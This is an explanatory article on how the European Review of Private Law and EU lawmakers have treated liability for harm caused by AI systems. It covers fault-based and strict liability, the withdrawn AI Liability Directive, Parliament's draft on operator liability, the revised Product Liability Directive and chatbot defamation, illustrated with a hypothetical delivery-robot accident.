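# The European Review of Private Law on AI liability and legal personhood

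## The journal and the legal questions its authors ask about AI

The *European Review of Private Law* (ERPL) is a comparative law journal published by Kluwer Law International, part of the Dutch group Wolters Kluwer. Private law governs relations among people and companies, including contracts, property, inheritance and compensation for harm. Much of it is still national, even inside the European Union, so French and German courts can decide the same dispute differently. The journal's authors compare national rules and debate whether Europe needs common ones. Since about 2020, part of that debate has concerned artificial intelligence, particularly who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

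Ewoud Hondius, a professor at Utrecht, and the Belgian jurist Marcel Storme founded the *European Review of Private Law* in 1992. The first volume followed in 1993, and Matthias E. Storme opened volume 26 (2018) with an editorial on the journal's twenty-five years. It began as a quarterly, and an old University of Warwick directory entry, *European Review of Private Law*, gives the price as 500 guilders a year. It now has six issues a year, some of them double, and Wolters Kluwer's *Journals Catalogue 2022* (2022) listed the print subscription at 1,025 euros.

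Hondius was still an editor in 2014, alongside Matthias Storme. Storme now shares the post with André Janssen, a professor of private law at Nijmegen. Janssen's fields include AI, contract and tort, according to Radboud University's *Prof. A.U. Janssen (André)*. Storme signed the editorial in the journal's last issue of 2025, and Janssen signed one the following spring.

The journal has a title in English, French and German, and authors may write in any of the three. Marcel Storme used to oversee the equal treatment of the languages, but most articles are now in English. Of the nine articles in the last issue of 2025, eight were in English and one was in German. Many articles still come with summaries in the other languages. The journal's stated aim is to provide a forum that helps European private law develop, and the editors accept work on a single country's law only if it has strong cross-border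 interest.

Matthias Storme explained why comparing legal systems is useful in the editorial *A Call for Modesty and Comity* (2019). Two countries may reach the same result by different routes, or have solutions that look alike from a distance but are really different. In Storme's view, studying these cases teaches a sense of pluralism and a form of modesty.

A case note in most law journals is one lawyer's comment on one judgment, but in the European Review of Private Law, lawyers from several countries often comment on the same judgment, each from the standpoint of their own law. A 2026 double issue gave over a hundred pages to an Italian ruling of December 2023 on unjust enrichment, the claim by which someone recovers a gain that another person made at their expense without a legal basis. Italian law makes this claim subsidiary, meaning a claimant may use it only when no other claim is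 available. In the ruling, Italy's Court of Cassation kept this rule but softened the strict version that had prevailed.

Elena Bargelli introduced the ruling, and seven comments followed, from French, Spanish, German, Dutch, Belgian, Anglo-Scots and Latin American perspectives. Gerhard Dannemann explained, in the summary on Kluwer Law Online's *European Review of Private Law* (2026) page, that German law has no subsidiarity rule. It prevents conflicts between claims by other means, chiefly by requiring that the enrichment lack a legal ground. Dutch law has no subsidiarity rule either. An Italian lawyer who thought the rule indispensable would learn from these comments that two other legal systems manage without it, and what one of them uses instead. The same kind of comparison is useful for AI, because it can show whether an existing rule somewhere in Europe already covers robots before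 anyone drafts a new one.

### From a book review to a special issue

The journal's authors were comparing liability rules before they turned to AI. In the 2018 volume, Eleonora Rajneri, Duncan Fairgrieve and two colleagues compared how four European legal systems compensate people for damage from vaccines. An early sign of interest in AI is the 2020 volume's *Book Review* of a collection on liability for artificial intelligence and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection). Two years later, Tycho de Graaf and Gitta Veldt wrote about what the then-proposed AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI systems, would mean for product safety, contracts and liability.

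The journal's largest single effort on AI was the 2023 special issue "AI and Private Law" (volume 31, issue 2/3), edited by Jan De Bruyne and Martin Ebers. Their six-page *Editorial for the special issue* (2023) precedes nine articles on AI, about 260 pages in all.

Three of the nine concern contracts. Cristina Poncibò wrote on AI as a means of communication in contract law, Silvia Martinelli on software that helps firms manage their contracts, and Hannes Claes and Maarten Herbosch on clauses that limit a party's liability when AI is involved. Orian Dheu and De Bruyne took tort law, the law of compensation for harm outside contract. Victor Schollaert asked whether AI systems should have legal personality. The other four articles are further from the question of who pays:

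- Matthias Van der Haegen on statistical prediction of court decisions as a way to settle disputes
- Emre Bayamlıoğlu on intellectual property and the transparency of machine learning
- Michiel Poesen on private international law, the rules that determine which country's courts and law apply to a cross-border case
- Christof Koolen on consumer protection and its separation from competition and data law

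Only one of the issue's nine articles is directly about tort, so the issue covers liability in the narrow sense less than its title suggests. For product liability in particular, the volumes before and after it matter at least as much.

The editors wanted to fill a different gap, which RAILS (2023), a society for the law of robotics and AI, described when it announced a webinar on the journal issue. It said that scholars had written plenty about AI in single areas of law, from employment to transport, but few had examined whether the basic institutions and principles of European private law need rethinking. That seems a fair description of the literature at the time. It is less clear whether nine articles on nine topics can fill the gap, since most of them also take one area each, but their range is unusual, and Schollaert's question at least concerns the foundations. Seven of the articles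 had at least one author on the webinar programme, RAILS's *AI and Private Law* (2023), which listed Janssen for the closing remarks.

Janssen has since returned to the subject in a four-page editorial in the European Review of Private Law (2024), "The Use of ChatGPT by the Judge: What Can Go Wrong, Goes Wrong". That summer, a lower-court judge in the Netherlands asked ChatGPT for the average life of a solar panel and the average price of electricity while deciding a dispute between neighbours over solar panels. Legal IT Insider's *Dutch judge causes storm by using ChatGPT for fact checking in judgment* (2024) quotes the media expert Henk van Ess as "shocked by so much incompetence". Leiden University's *Bart Custers writes blog post on judge who used ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Custers, a professor of law and data science, saw no cause for panic and thought judges could use such tools if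 there were clear ground rules.

Fairgrieve, of the vaccine study, returned in the European Review of Private Law in 2025 with Geraint Howells to examine the Revised Product Liability Directive, the EU's new rules on defective products. Later that year, Arindam Basu and Anshuman Sahoo wrote on contracting with AI. The double issue of spring 2026 opens with Janssen's editorial on "AI-induced psychosis", a label for delusions linked to heavy chatbot use, and includes an article by Laura Herrerías Castro on generative AI and defamation. A few years ago the usual examples were self-driving cars and surgical robots, which can cause physical injury. Chatbots can damage someone's reputation or mental health, and the law does not treat all of these losses alike.

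### What an injured person has to prove

An invented case helps distinguish the rules. A company uses a robot to deliver parcels. A week after the robot's maker updates its software, the robot injures a pedestrian, causing a loss of 80,000 euros. Nobody yet knows the cause. The update may have changed how the robot behaves near people, or the company may have sent it down a pavement that was too crowded for it.

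Safety regulation is meant to stop such accidents, but it won't stop all of them. The New Technologies Formation, an expert group that advised the European Commission on liability, started from the premise that when safety rules fail to prevent damage, victims look to private law, above all tort law. The pedestrian has no contract with the company or the maker, so this claim begins in tort law.

**Fault-based liability** requires the claimant to show that the defendant breached a duty or acted carelessly. To win against the company, the pedestrian would have to identify something a careful business would have done differently, such as testing the robot after the update or keeping it off busy streets. The pedestrian must also show that this carelessness caused the injury. If the company took reasonable care, it pays nothing, however bad the injury.

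**Strict liability** does not depend on the defendant's fault. The pedestrian would still have to prove the injury and its link to the robot, but the company could not avoid liability by proving it had been careful. The usual justification is that whoever runs a risky activity for their own benefit should bear its costs. Most European countries already apply such a rule to people who keep cars. In the AI debate, the rule would likely apply to the operator (here, the delivery company), meaning the person who controls the risk of an AI system in use and benefits from its operation.

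National laws already differ on this point. French law makes a person liable without fault for damage caused by things in their keeping, and a delivery robot looks very much like such a thing. German law imposes strict liability only through statutes on particular dangers, and otherwise a claimant normally has to prove fault. The same injured pedestrian could therefore have a fairly easy claim against the company in Lyon and a hard one in Cologne.

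**Product liability** makes a manufacturer liable, without proof of fault, for damage caused by a defective product. The EU has had common rules on this since 1985 under a directive, a type of EU law that sets the result and leaves each member state to write it into national law. The pedestrian does not have to show that the maker's engineers were careless. But a robot can injure someone without being defective, so the pedestrian has to prove both the defect and its link to the injury. The pedestrian may pursue the maker and the company together, but may not collect the 80,000 euros twice.

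All of this depends on the **burden of proof**, the rule that decides which party loses if a fact is not proved. Suppose that after hearing every expert, the judge can't tell whether the company's carelessness caused the accident. The judge ordinarily doesn't split the loss, so on the same evidence the pedestrian gets nothing if the burden lies on the pedestrian, and the company pays all 80,000 euros if it lies on the company.

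The standard of proof also varies between countries. An English civil court decides whether a fact is more likely than not, while a German court must generally be convinced of it, so a claimant with a 60 per cent case might win in England and lose in Germany. Lawmakers who want to help claimants without abandoning fault often use a rebuttable presumption, under which the court takes a fact as true until the other side disproves it. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, since withdrawn, relied on such presumptions.

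These rules depend on **legal personality**, the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. Human beings and companies have it, so the pedestrian can sue the delivery firm itself as well as the people who work there. The robot doesn't have it, so it can't owe or own money, and a court can't order it to pay. Schollaert's article is about whether AI systems should have legal personality.

### Why AI makes these claims harder

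People have long sued over dangerous machines such as lifts and trams. Robots are harder for the courts mainly because of three features.

One is opacity. Engineers do not write out a machine-learning system's behaviour rule by rule. It comes from training on data, which produces a great many numerical settings that mean little to a person who reads them. An expert can usually point to the broken part of a brake, but may find no "turn left here" instruction in the robot's software. The records that could help are in the hands of the company or the maker, which the pedestrian wants to sue.

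Lawyers also call the system autonomous, meaning that it acts without step-by-step human direction, sometimes in situations that no one planned for. This mainly complicates claims based on fault, because carelessness normally requires a danger that a sensible person would have foreseen, and the company can reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular swerve.

The last is the number of contributors. The maker built the robot, but another firm may have supplied the vision software and a third the training data. The company chose the route. The update came after the sale, so the robot that hit the pedestrian differed slightly from the one the company had bought. Each of these parties can blame the others, and a claimant who must prove what one of them did wrong, and that it caused the injury, may fail against all of them even if someone in the chain obviously made a mistake.

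Others draw up the list differently. The European Law Institute, a body of European jurists, responded to the Commission in *Public Consultation on Civil Liability*. The response has headings for autonomy and opacity but also for "vulnerability" and "openness", and a separate one for causation.

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, published in the *Tort Law Review*, Daria Kim (2023) doubts that autonomy should be central to questions of AI liability. Kim argues that describing software as "autonomous" or "unpredictable" treats it as a person and so misleads lawyers judging whether existing liability rules are good enough. In Kim's view, people bring AI into the world through particular applications, and the main difficulty is that the causal path from human conduct to harm involves so many people.

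This is persuasive for the robot case, where every possible cause (the update, the route, the decision to use a robot on a pavement at all) is something a person or a firm did. It's a little less persuasive as a reason to drop autonomy altogether, because the company has a real defence to a fault-based claim if it couldn't have foreseen the accident. How we explain the problem still affects which remedy we choose. Someone who thinks the problem is that machines now act for themselves may want to make the machine answerable. If the problem is that too many people contributed to the accident, it's more natural to make the claimant's case easier to prove or to choose in advance which of those people will pay.

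## Easing proof of fault or imposing strict liability on operators

A lawmaker who wants to help the injured pedestrian can make fault easier to prove, or make whoever runs the robot pay regardless of fault. The European Parliament requested the second option, strict liability, in its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The European Commission proposed easing proof instead in its *AI Liability Directive* (2022). Neither became law. *Non-contractual Liability in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a study in the first 2023 issue of the European Review of Private Law, presents the main EU initiatives and starts from the view that existing rules don't seem well equipped for the risks.

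### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The Commission's proposal was short, and nearly all of its substance was in Articles 3 and 4. Both applied only to non-contractual claims for damage that an AI system caused through its output or its failure to produce an output. The proposal didn't apply if the system merely advised a person who then made the harmful decision, because the Commission thought such cases were no harder to prove than cases without AI.

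Article 3 would have let a court order providers (broadly, the makers) or business users of high-risk AI systems to hand over relevant evidence. The AI Act obliges both to keep technical documents and logs, but it gives an injured person no right to see them. Someone who had not yet sued could also have applied for an order, if the holder of the evidence had already refused a direct request and the facts made a claim plausible. The court would have limited the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and could have protected trade secrets by restricting who read the documents.

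If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the missing evidence concerned. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. Refusing the claimant's private request would not have triggered it, and neither would disobedience by someone the claimant was not suing.

Article 4 dealt with causation. A claimant who has proved carelessness must still show that it made the AI system behave as it did. The court would have presumed this link on three conditions:

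- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The claimant could prove this or rely on the presumption in Article 3.
- In the circumstances, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

According to the European Commission, if a business must keep its AI system within a certain area and an accident happens outside it, the breach probably influenced the system's output. The Commission said that failing to file legally required documents with an authority would not count as a likely influence on the output in a claim for physical injury.

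Another limit was that only breaches of certain AI Act duties counted against the provider of a high-risk AI system. These duties covered training data, transparency, design for human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction or recall. The main breaches that counted against business users were ignoring the instructions, failing to monitor the system and giving it unsuitable data, but breaches of other duties could count too. It's hard to see why the list should be closed only for providers.

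The presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For systems that were not high-risk, it applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. It did not cover a private person who simply switched on a device and used it as intended. Any defendant could rebut it, in particular by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

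### The delivery robot under the proposal

In this example, the delivery robot is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. The pedestrian asks the company for the robot's logs and the maker for its records of the update, but both refuse. A court sees a medical report and a witness statement about the robot's swerve, finds the claim plausible and orders disclosure.

Suppose the logs show that the company sent the robot down a pavement more crowded than the instructions allowed. The limit was meant to protect pedestrians, and a crowd could well have made the robot swerve. The court therefore presumes that the breach caused the swerve, and the company pays the 80,000 euros unless it can prove otherwise. It might do that with tests in which the updated robot also swerved on empty pavements. Those tests would help the pedestrian's claim against the maker, because they suggest the robot was not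 accurate or robust enough.

If the pedestrian sued and the company withheld the logs despite a court order to disclose them, the court would presume the breach. That presumed breach could then support the presumption of a causal link.

But if the logs show that the company followed every instruction, there is no breach for Article 4 to connect to the accident. If the maker has also met its duties, the fault-based claim fails. And if the robot isn't high-risk, the pedestrian can't get an Article 3 order.

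National law would have decided almost everything else, including what counts as fault, how certain the court must be, which losses a claimant can recover and how liability is divided among several wrongdoers. Member states could also have kept rules more favourable to claimants, so the pedestrian in Lyon could have continued to rely on French strict liability instead of the directive, which the pedestrian in Cologne would have needed.

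### How much the proposal would have helped

The best argument for the proposal is that it addressed the actual obstacle, which is victims' lack of access to evidence. A pedestrian who can't see the logs can't tell whom to sue, or whether to sue at all, and companies have to keep the logs anyway. The proposal also covered any kind of damage that national law recognises, including discrimination, and countries could have adopted it without redefining fault.

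The European Commission's proposal was also a political compromise. Among the 233 responses to its consultation, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most business respondents called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool and left strict liability to a review five years after the deadline for national laws. Its reasons for waiting were that national traditions differ and that AI products that could endanger the general public were not yet widely on the market, though the second reason supports only postponing strict liability.

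The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, calls the Commission's approach half-hearted. He welcomes the disclosure rule but thinks too few people could use it. Claimants in discrimination cases already have to present facts that suggest a violation, and they often can't gather them. He would require claimants to show only damage and the involvement of an AI system, with a stricter test for competitors who may be after trade secrets. He also notes that a defendant had to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so one that had unlawfully kept no logs might have had nothing to hand over.

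Hacker's main example is a bank whose face recognition software wrongly identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as a robber. The bank's system freezes her assets, she misses payments, and she loses her home. Only a quarter of the images used to train the software showed women. Article 4 helps her claim against the developer. If she proves that the training data did not meet the AI Act's requirements, the court presumes that this led to the misidentification. She still has to pay an expert to prove that the data did not meet them.

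Article 4's presumption doesn't help Ms Smith against the bank, because it only links fault to the software's output. The bank's fault was to let the software act without a human check, but a check would have come after the software had named her, so it could not have changed the output. She needs the court to presume that the missing check caused her *loss*, and Article 4 didn't provide for that. This looks like a drafting error, though a fixable one. It matters less for the delivery robot, which produces new outputs as it moves, so a supervisor who steps in can change what it does next.

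I doubt that better drafting would have made the directive very important. Product liability already covers makers, and the Commission proposed similar rules on disclosure and presumptions for those claims in the same package. Business users have few duties under the AI Act, and one that follows the instructions and supervises the system has usually done nothing that would trigger Article 4. The directive would have mattered most for harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination and some purely financial losses.

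### Parliament's strict liability for operators

The European Parliament adopted its model by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It wanted a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and attached a draft. The draft would have made the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for harm the system caused. The operator could not have avoided liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, but only by showing that the harm was due to force majeure, an extraordinary outside event.

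The draft distinguished two kinds of operator. The delivery company, which runs the robot for its own benefit, would be the "frontend" operator. A "backend" operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. The robot's maker might be one because it keeps updating the software, but the draft excluded backend operators already covered by product liability law. If there were several operators, the victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and the operators would then divide it according to how much control each had over the risk.

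Parliament defined high risk differently from the AI Act, so the same robot could be high-risk under one text and not the other. Under Parliament's definition, an autonomous system was high-risk if it had a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. An annex was to list all such systems, and the Commission was to review it at least every six months.

If the annex lists delivery robots, the pedestrian has to prove the injury and the robot's part in it. The company or its insurer then pays the 80,000 euros, provided that the sum consists of losses the draft covers, such as medical costs and lost earnings. The pedestrian can get the money before anyone finds out whether the update or the crowded pavement was to blame. That question may come up later if the company tries to recover some of the money from the maker, but that dispute would be between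 two businesses that have the records.

Insurance was compulsory for high-risk systems, and compensation was capped at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for damage to property or serious immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Each cap applied to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If one malfunction injured five people who each lost 800,000 euros, their claims would total 4 million, and each would receive 400,000. Caps make a risk easier to insure, but these would have left the victims of the worst accidents only partly compensated.

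For all other systems, Parliament kept fault-based liability but presumed that the operator was at fault. If the robot were not on the list, the company could avoid liability by proving that it chose a suitable robot, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed the available updates. Oddly, installing the update would count in the company's favour even if the update caused the accident. A company that had taken all these steps would pay nothing, unless a hacker had interfered with the robot and could not be found or could not pay. The company would then have to compensate the pedestrian.

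### Whether the operator is the right person to pay

Parliament compared the operator to a car owner. The operator controls a risk to strangers who have no contract with it and may not know that an AI system is nearby, and it will often be the first party they can identify. Hacker adds the economic argument that liability for carelessness gives a business a reason to be careful, while having to pay for every accident also gives it a reason to consider how many robots to deploy. Strict liability also spares the court an expensive inquiry into what careful use of a new technology would have required.

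One objection to holding operators strictly liable is that they control less and less of what an autonomous system does. A company that runs delivery robots can choose their route, but only the maker can rewrite the software, so a rule meant to prevent accidents should put pressure on the maker. The company could also reduce accidents by running fewer robots, but the maker could achieve much the same by charging according to use. In Germany and France, the strict liability that already applies to people who keep cars also covers self-driving cars.

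This is a strong argument against making the operator *alone* responsible, but a weaker one against strict operator liability, because a victim needs someone to pay now and the operator can pass the cost on to the maker through their contract. The existing national rules also have gaps. For example, a rule for cars may not help someone knocked over by a small robot on a pavement.

Strict liability also raises a problem for systems that cause losses when they work correctly. A credit-scoring system that rejects an applicant who can't repay still denies that person a loan, but a bank shouldn't have to compensate every rejected applicant. Hacker would therefore confine strict liability to high-risk and prohibited systems that should cause no harm when they work properly, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. For high-risk scoring systems, he would presume causation and either fault or a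 defect, and let the defendant show that the decision was sound. He would also extend strict liability to manufacturers, which addresses much of the objection about control.

### The choices inside each reform

The article on tort law in the journal's 2023 special issue argues more generally that every policy decision on AI liability raises several further choices, and that a recommendation may be too simple to put into practice if it skips them. The article uses the burden of proof and strict liability as its two examples.

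The EU drafts ease the burden of proof in different ways. The Commission proposed presuming the causal link once the claimant has established a breach, while Parliament proposed presuming fault itself for ordinary systems. With either presumption, the lawmaker must decide what triggers it, what rebuts it, and whether the claimant gets to see the evidence first. A lawmaker imposing strict liability must decide who counts as the operator, which systems and losses the rule covers, what defences remain, and whether liability is capped. Compulsory insurance is hard to price because insurers have few past claims to work from. Parliament recognised this but rejected using an EU fund of public money to fill gaps in insurance cover.

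When an accident crosses borders, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies by default. If a company from Lyon runs a robot that injures someone in Cologne, German law normally governs the claim. Michiel Poesen's *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examines whether the present EU rules can handle such claims and discusses a new rule on applicable law in Parliament's draft. The choice of law would have mattered under either reform, because the Commission left most of liability law to the member states, and even Parliament's regulation left compensation and time limits for ordinary systems to the law of the place where the harm occurred.

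### The withdrawal and the case for trying again

In February 2025 the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it foresaw no agreement on the text. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach, and it has since withdrawn the directive.

Between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, Parliament's legal affairs committee received *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study it had requested from Andrea Bertolini, an associate professor of private law. Bertolini compared four options: withdraw the directive, keep it as it was, add a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI systems, or turn it into a strict liability regime. He preferred strict liability, ideally in a regulation, and considered the fault-based rule an acceptable second best.

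His version would make a single operator liable to the victim, the one who controls the system and benefits economically from it. That operator could spread the cost through prices, insurance and claims against others in the supply chain. The victim would no longer have to prove fault, so the court would have little need for disclosure orders or presumptions.

Bertolini feared that withdrawing the directive would leave each country to write its own rules, and pointed to German legislation on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI. Yet he thought keeping it unchanged would be even worse, because national courts would find it complicated and fall back on familiar rules, and its existence would hinder a better law. The European Commission had instead estimated that its approach would reduce fragmentation and add between 500 million and 1.1 billion euros to the value of the EU's AI market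 in 2025.

No court ever applied the directive, so both forecasts remain untested. Bertolini is probably right that it would have done little for uniformity, since it left the definition of fault to national law and allowed more generous national rules. His claim that it would have been worse than nothing is harder to accept, because a pedestrian in Cologne would at least have had a court order for the logs.

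De Graaf and Veldt considered the AI Act's effects on liability in the journal in 2022. Even without the directive, the Act can matter in fault-based claims. In German law, breaching a statute meant to protect people like the claimant can itself be a tort, and elsewhere a court may treat such a breach as a sign of carelessness. But some of the Act's duties are vague, so it is unclear, for example, how accurate a robot on a busy pavement must be. National courts will also have to decide which duties protect individual victims. Even where a court accepts the Act as a measure of fault, the pedestrian must prove the breach and its link to the accident under national rules of evidence.

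## Relying on product liability, and the harms it leaves out

With the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, the main new EU law for people injured by AI systems is the Revised Product Liability Directive. It is arguably enough for most claims. It holds the maker, who can change the software, liable without fault, and it offers claimants disclosure and presumptions much like those in the withdrawn proposal. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) describes liability without fault as the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. The argument for relying on the directive is strong for physical injury and property damage, but much weaker for harm to a person's reputation, privacy or mental health.

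### Software, learning and updates

Lawyers argued for years over whether software sold on its own was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into something it sells is still liable for the software's defects.

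A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular pedestrian expected. Courts must consider foreseeable use, safety rules and whether the product can keep learning after its sale. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, add that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Unforeseeability is therefore a much weaker defence for the maker than for a delivery company facing a fault-based claim.

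A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The biggest change for AI is that this defence now fails if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, and the cause was within the maker's control. Control lasts as long as the maker can send updates. If the owner ignores a safety update that the maker supplied, the maker is not liable for its absence.

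According to the recitals, the directive also creates no duty to provide updates, which seems odd given that it makes firms liable for missing ones. A firm may stop supporting its robots, but it seems to remain liable if they become unsafe and it could still have fixed them.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has paid the victim may take over the claim and an organisation may sue on victims' behalf. The European Union limits compensation to losses that result from three kinds of damage:

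- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

National law determines whether victims also receive money for pain and suffering. Neither a contract nor national law may limit what the liable firm owes the victim, so there is no cap like those in Parliament's draft.

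The victim can sue the maker of the product and the maker of a defective component, such as the robot's vision software. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative are liable too. A shop or other distributor becomes liable if no responsible firm in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name either such a firm or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request. A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into use counts as its maker. The delivery company, which only runs the robot, isn't liable under the directive.

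### How the claimant proves a defect

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. But the pedestrian has to sue before requesting this evidence, whereas the withdrawn directive would have allowed some requests before a lawsuit. The order also binds only the defendant, so a pedestrian who sues the maker alone has to rely on national procedure, rather than this directive, to get logs that the delivery company holds.

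The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

A product that lacks legally required logging falls under the second of these, which partly closes the gap over missing logs that Hacker found in the withdrawn proposal. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

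A further presumption applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties, even after disclosure, because the technology is complex. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The maker can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive doesn't define "likely", but the recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. A claimant whose case is 60 per cent probable might therefore win even in Germany. The provision may add little in Ireland, where the ordinary standard of proof is already lower.

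### The delivery robot under the directive

Suppose the robot that injured the pedestrian is new enough for the directive to apply. The pedestrian sues the maker, and the court orders the maker to disclose its records of the update. The records show that the updated robot came too close to people when tested in crowds, which is good evidence of a defect. The court presumes that the defect caused the injury, because knocking someone down is the kind of accident one would expect from a robot that steers badly near people.

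The maker replies that its instructions told the company to avoid crowded pavements. But a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. Blaming the company for the route doesn't help either, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. The maker is liable even though the defect arrived with an update after the sale, because it supplied that update. It therefore pays the full 80,000 euros and may try to recover part of it from the company under national law.

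A maker also has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in its control. Finding a defect does not require explaining it, so an AI company could not establish this defence just by arguing that no one can fully explain a learned system's behaviour. If a crowd test would have shown the robot veering into people, the defect was discoverable even if no engineer could have said why it veered.

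The claim fails if the robot wasn't defective. For example, it may have swerved to avoid a child and hit the pedestrian because there was no safe path. Strict liability for operators would have covered this accident, but product liability does not. Whether a robot is defective depends largely on how safe people are entitled to expect it to be. The directive lists factors for courts to consider, but it doesn't specify whether a delivery robot has to be as safe as a careful human courier or safer. A robot isn't defective merely because a better one is on the market.

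### When and where the new rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products marketed before that date, so neither directive covered products first sold on the day itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

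Most robots now in use will stay under the old rules. An older robot may come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it after that date, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new. A routine repair wouldn't count, but an update that let a pavement robot drive on roads might, if the maker had not foreseen the change in its first risk assessment. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that changes substantially through its own continued learning.

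The directive must also become national law before a victim can normally rely on it against a private company. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this step, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany followed in October with an act that applies from 9 December, which Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability since 1989. Sweden is likely to be late, as Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027.

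As of August, France had not published a draft, and Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no known public progress. A French delay would matter less to the pedestrian in Lyon than a German delay would have mattered to one in Cologne, because French law already allows a strict liability claim.

National laws are meant to match the directive closely, but differences have appeared. Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, as the directive permits, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. Other differences may conflict with the directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", although the directive doesn't expressly let states vary it. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*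 that Finland's draft also limits court orders to existing evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the recital on compiling new documents.

### Expanding liability or business as usual

Howells and Fairgrieve titled their 2025 article in the European Review of Private Law "The New Product Liability Directive: Steadily Expanding Liability or Business as Usual?" The directive partly supports both descriptions. It adds software, updates, data loss and new defendants, but the claimant still bears the burden of proof, as in 1985, unless a presumption applies.

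De Boiscuille (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, finds this combination inadequate. He accepts that the reform brings AI within product liability but calls it "ultimately incomplete". He sees it as an update of an old regime, only partly adapted to the evidentiary and economic realities of the digital age, and thinks its ability to get victims compensated remains limited.

De Boiscuille's criticism may be too pessimistic about physical injuries. The rule on updates removes what would have been the maker's best defence in the robot case, and the presumption for complex technology is aimed at AI. It will take years to learn how generously courts apply the presumption, because victims must first be injured by products marketed after the starting date. The criticism is stronger for injuries without a defect and for losses the directive excludes, including discrimination and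 pure economic loss (financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property or data). Ms Smith, the misidentified bank customer in Hacker's example, would receive no compensation under the directive.

### False statements by chatbots

Suppose a chatbot tells a homeowner that a local builder has a conviction for fraud. The builder has none, but loses the job. Laura Herrerías Castro's "Liability of Generative AI for Defamation" (European Review of Private Law, 2026) considers three ways someone like the builder might claim against the chatbot's operator.

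Defamation law is the obvious route, but national rules are hard to apply to a sentence that no person intended or edited. The product liability directive counts the chatbot as a product but doesn't compensate for violations of personality rights, which protect interests such as reputation. Herrerías Castro therefore considers the general national rules on non-contractual liability the most promising route. To win, the builder would have to prove fault, which is difficult, and courts in different countries might disagree about the same output.

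She would make operators liable only if they know that an output is unlawful, usually because someone has notified them, and then fail to take reasonable steps to block it. Those steps could include filters or "machine unlearning" (techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). She reasons that operators can't foresee specific defamatory outputs. The rule resembles the one for online platforms that host other people's defamatory posts.

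This comparison is weak because a platform stores what someone else wrote, so the victim can at least try to sue the writer, whereas no one else wrote the chatbot's sentence. If the operator isn't liable until it receives a notice, the builder may be unable to get compensation from anyone for the job already lost. The builder may also never learn of the statement, because it appeared in a private conversation. Even after a notice, the chatbot can repeat the statement to someone else in different words.

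Foreseeability is a weak reason to treat a chatbot's operator differently from a robot's maker. The operator can't predict whom its chatbot will defame, but it knows that a system answering millions of questions about real people will sometimes make serious errors about them. The directive makes the robot's maker liable for unexpected behaviour because the maker chose to build a system capable of it, and the chatbot's operator made much the same choice.

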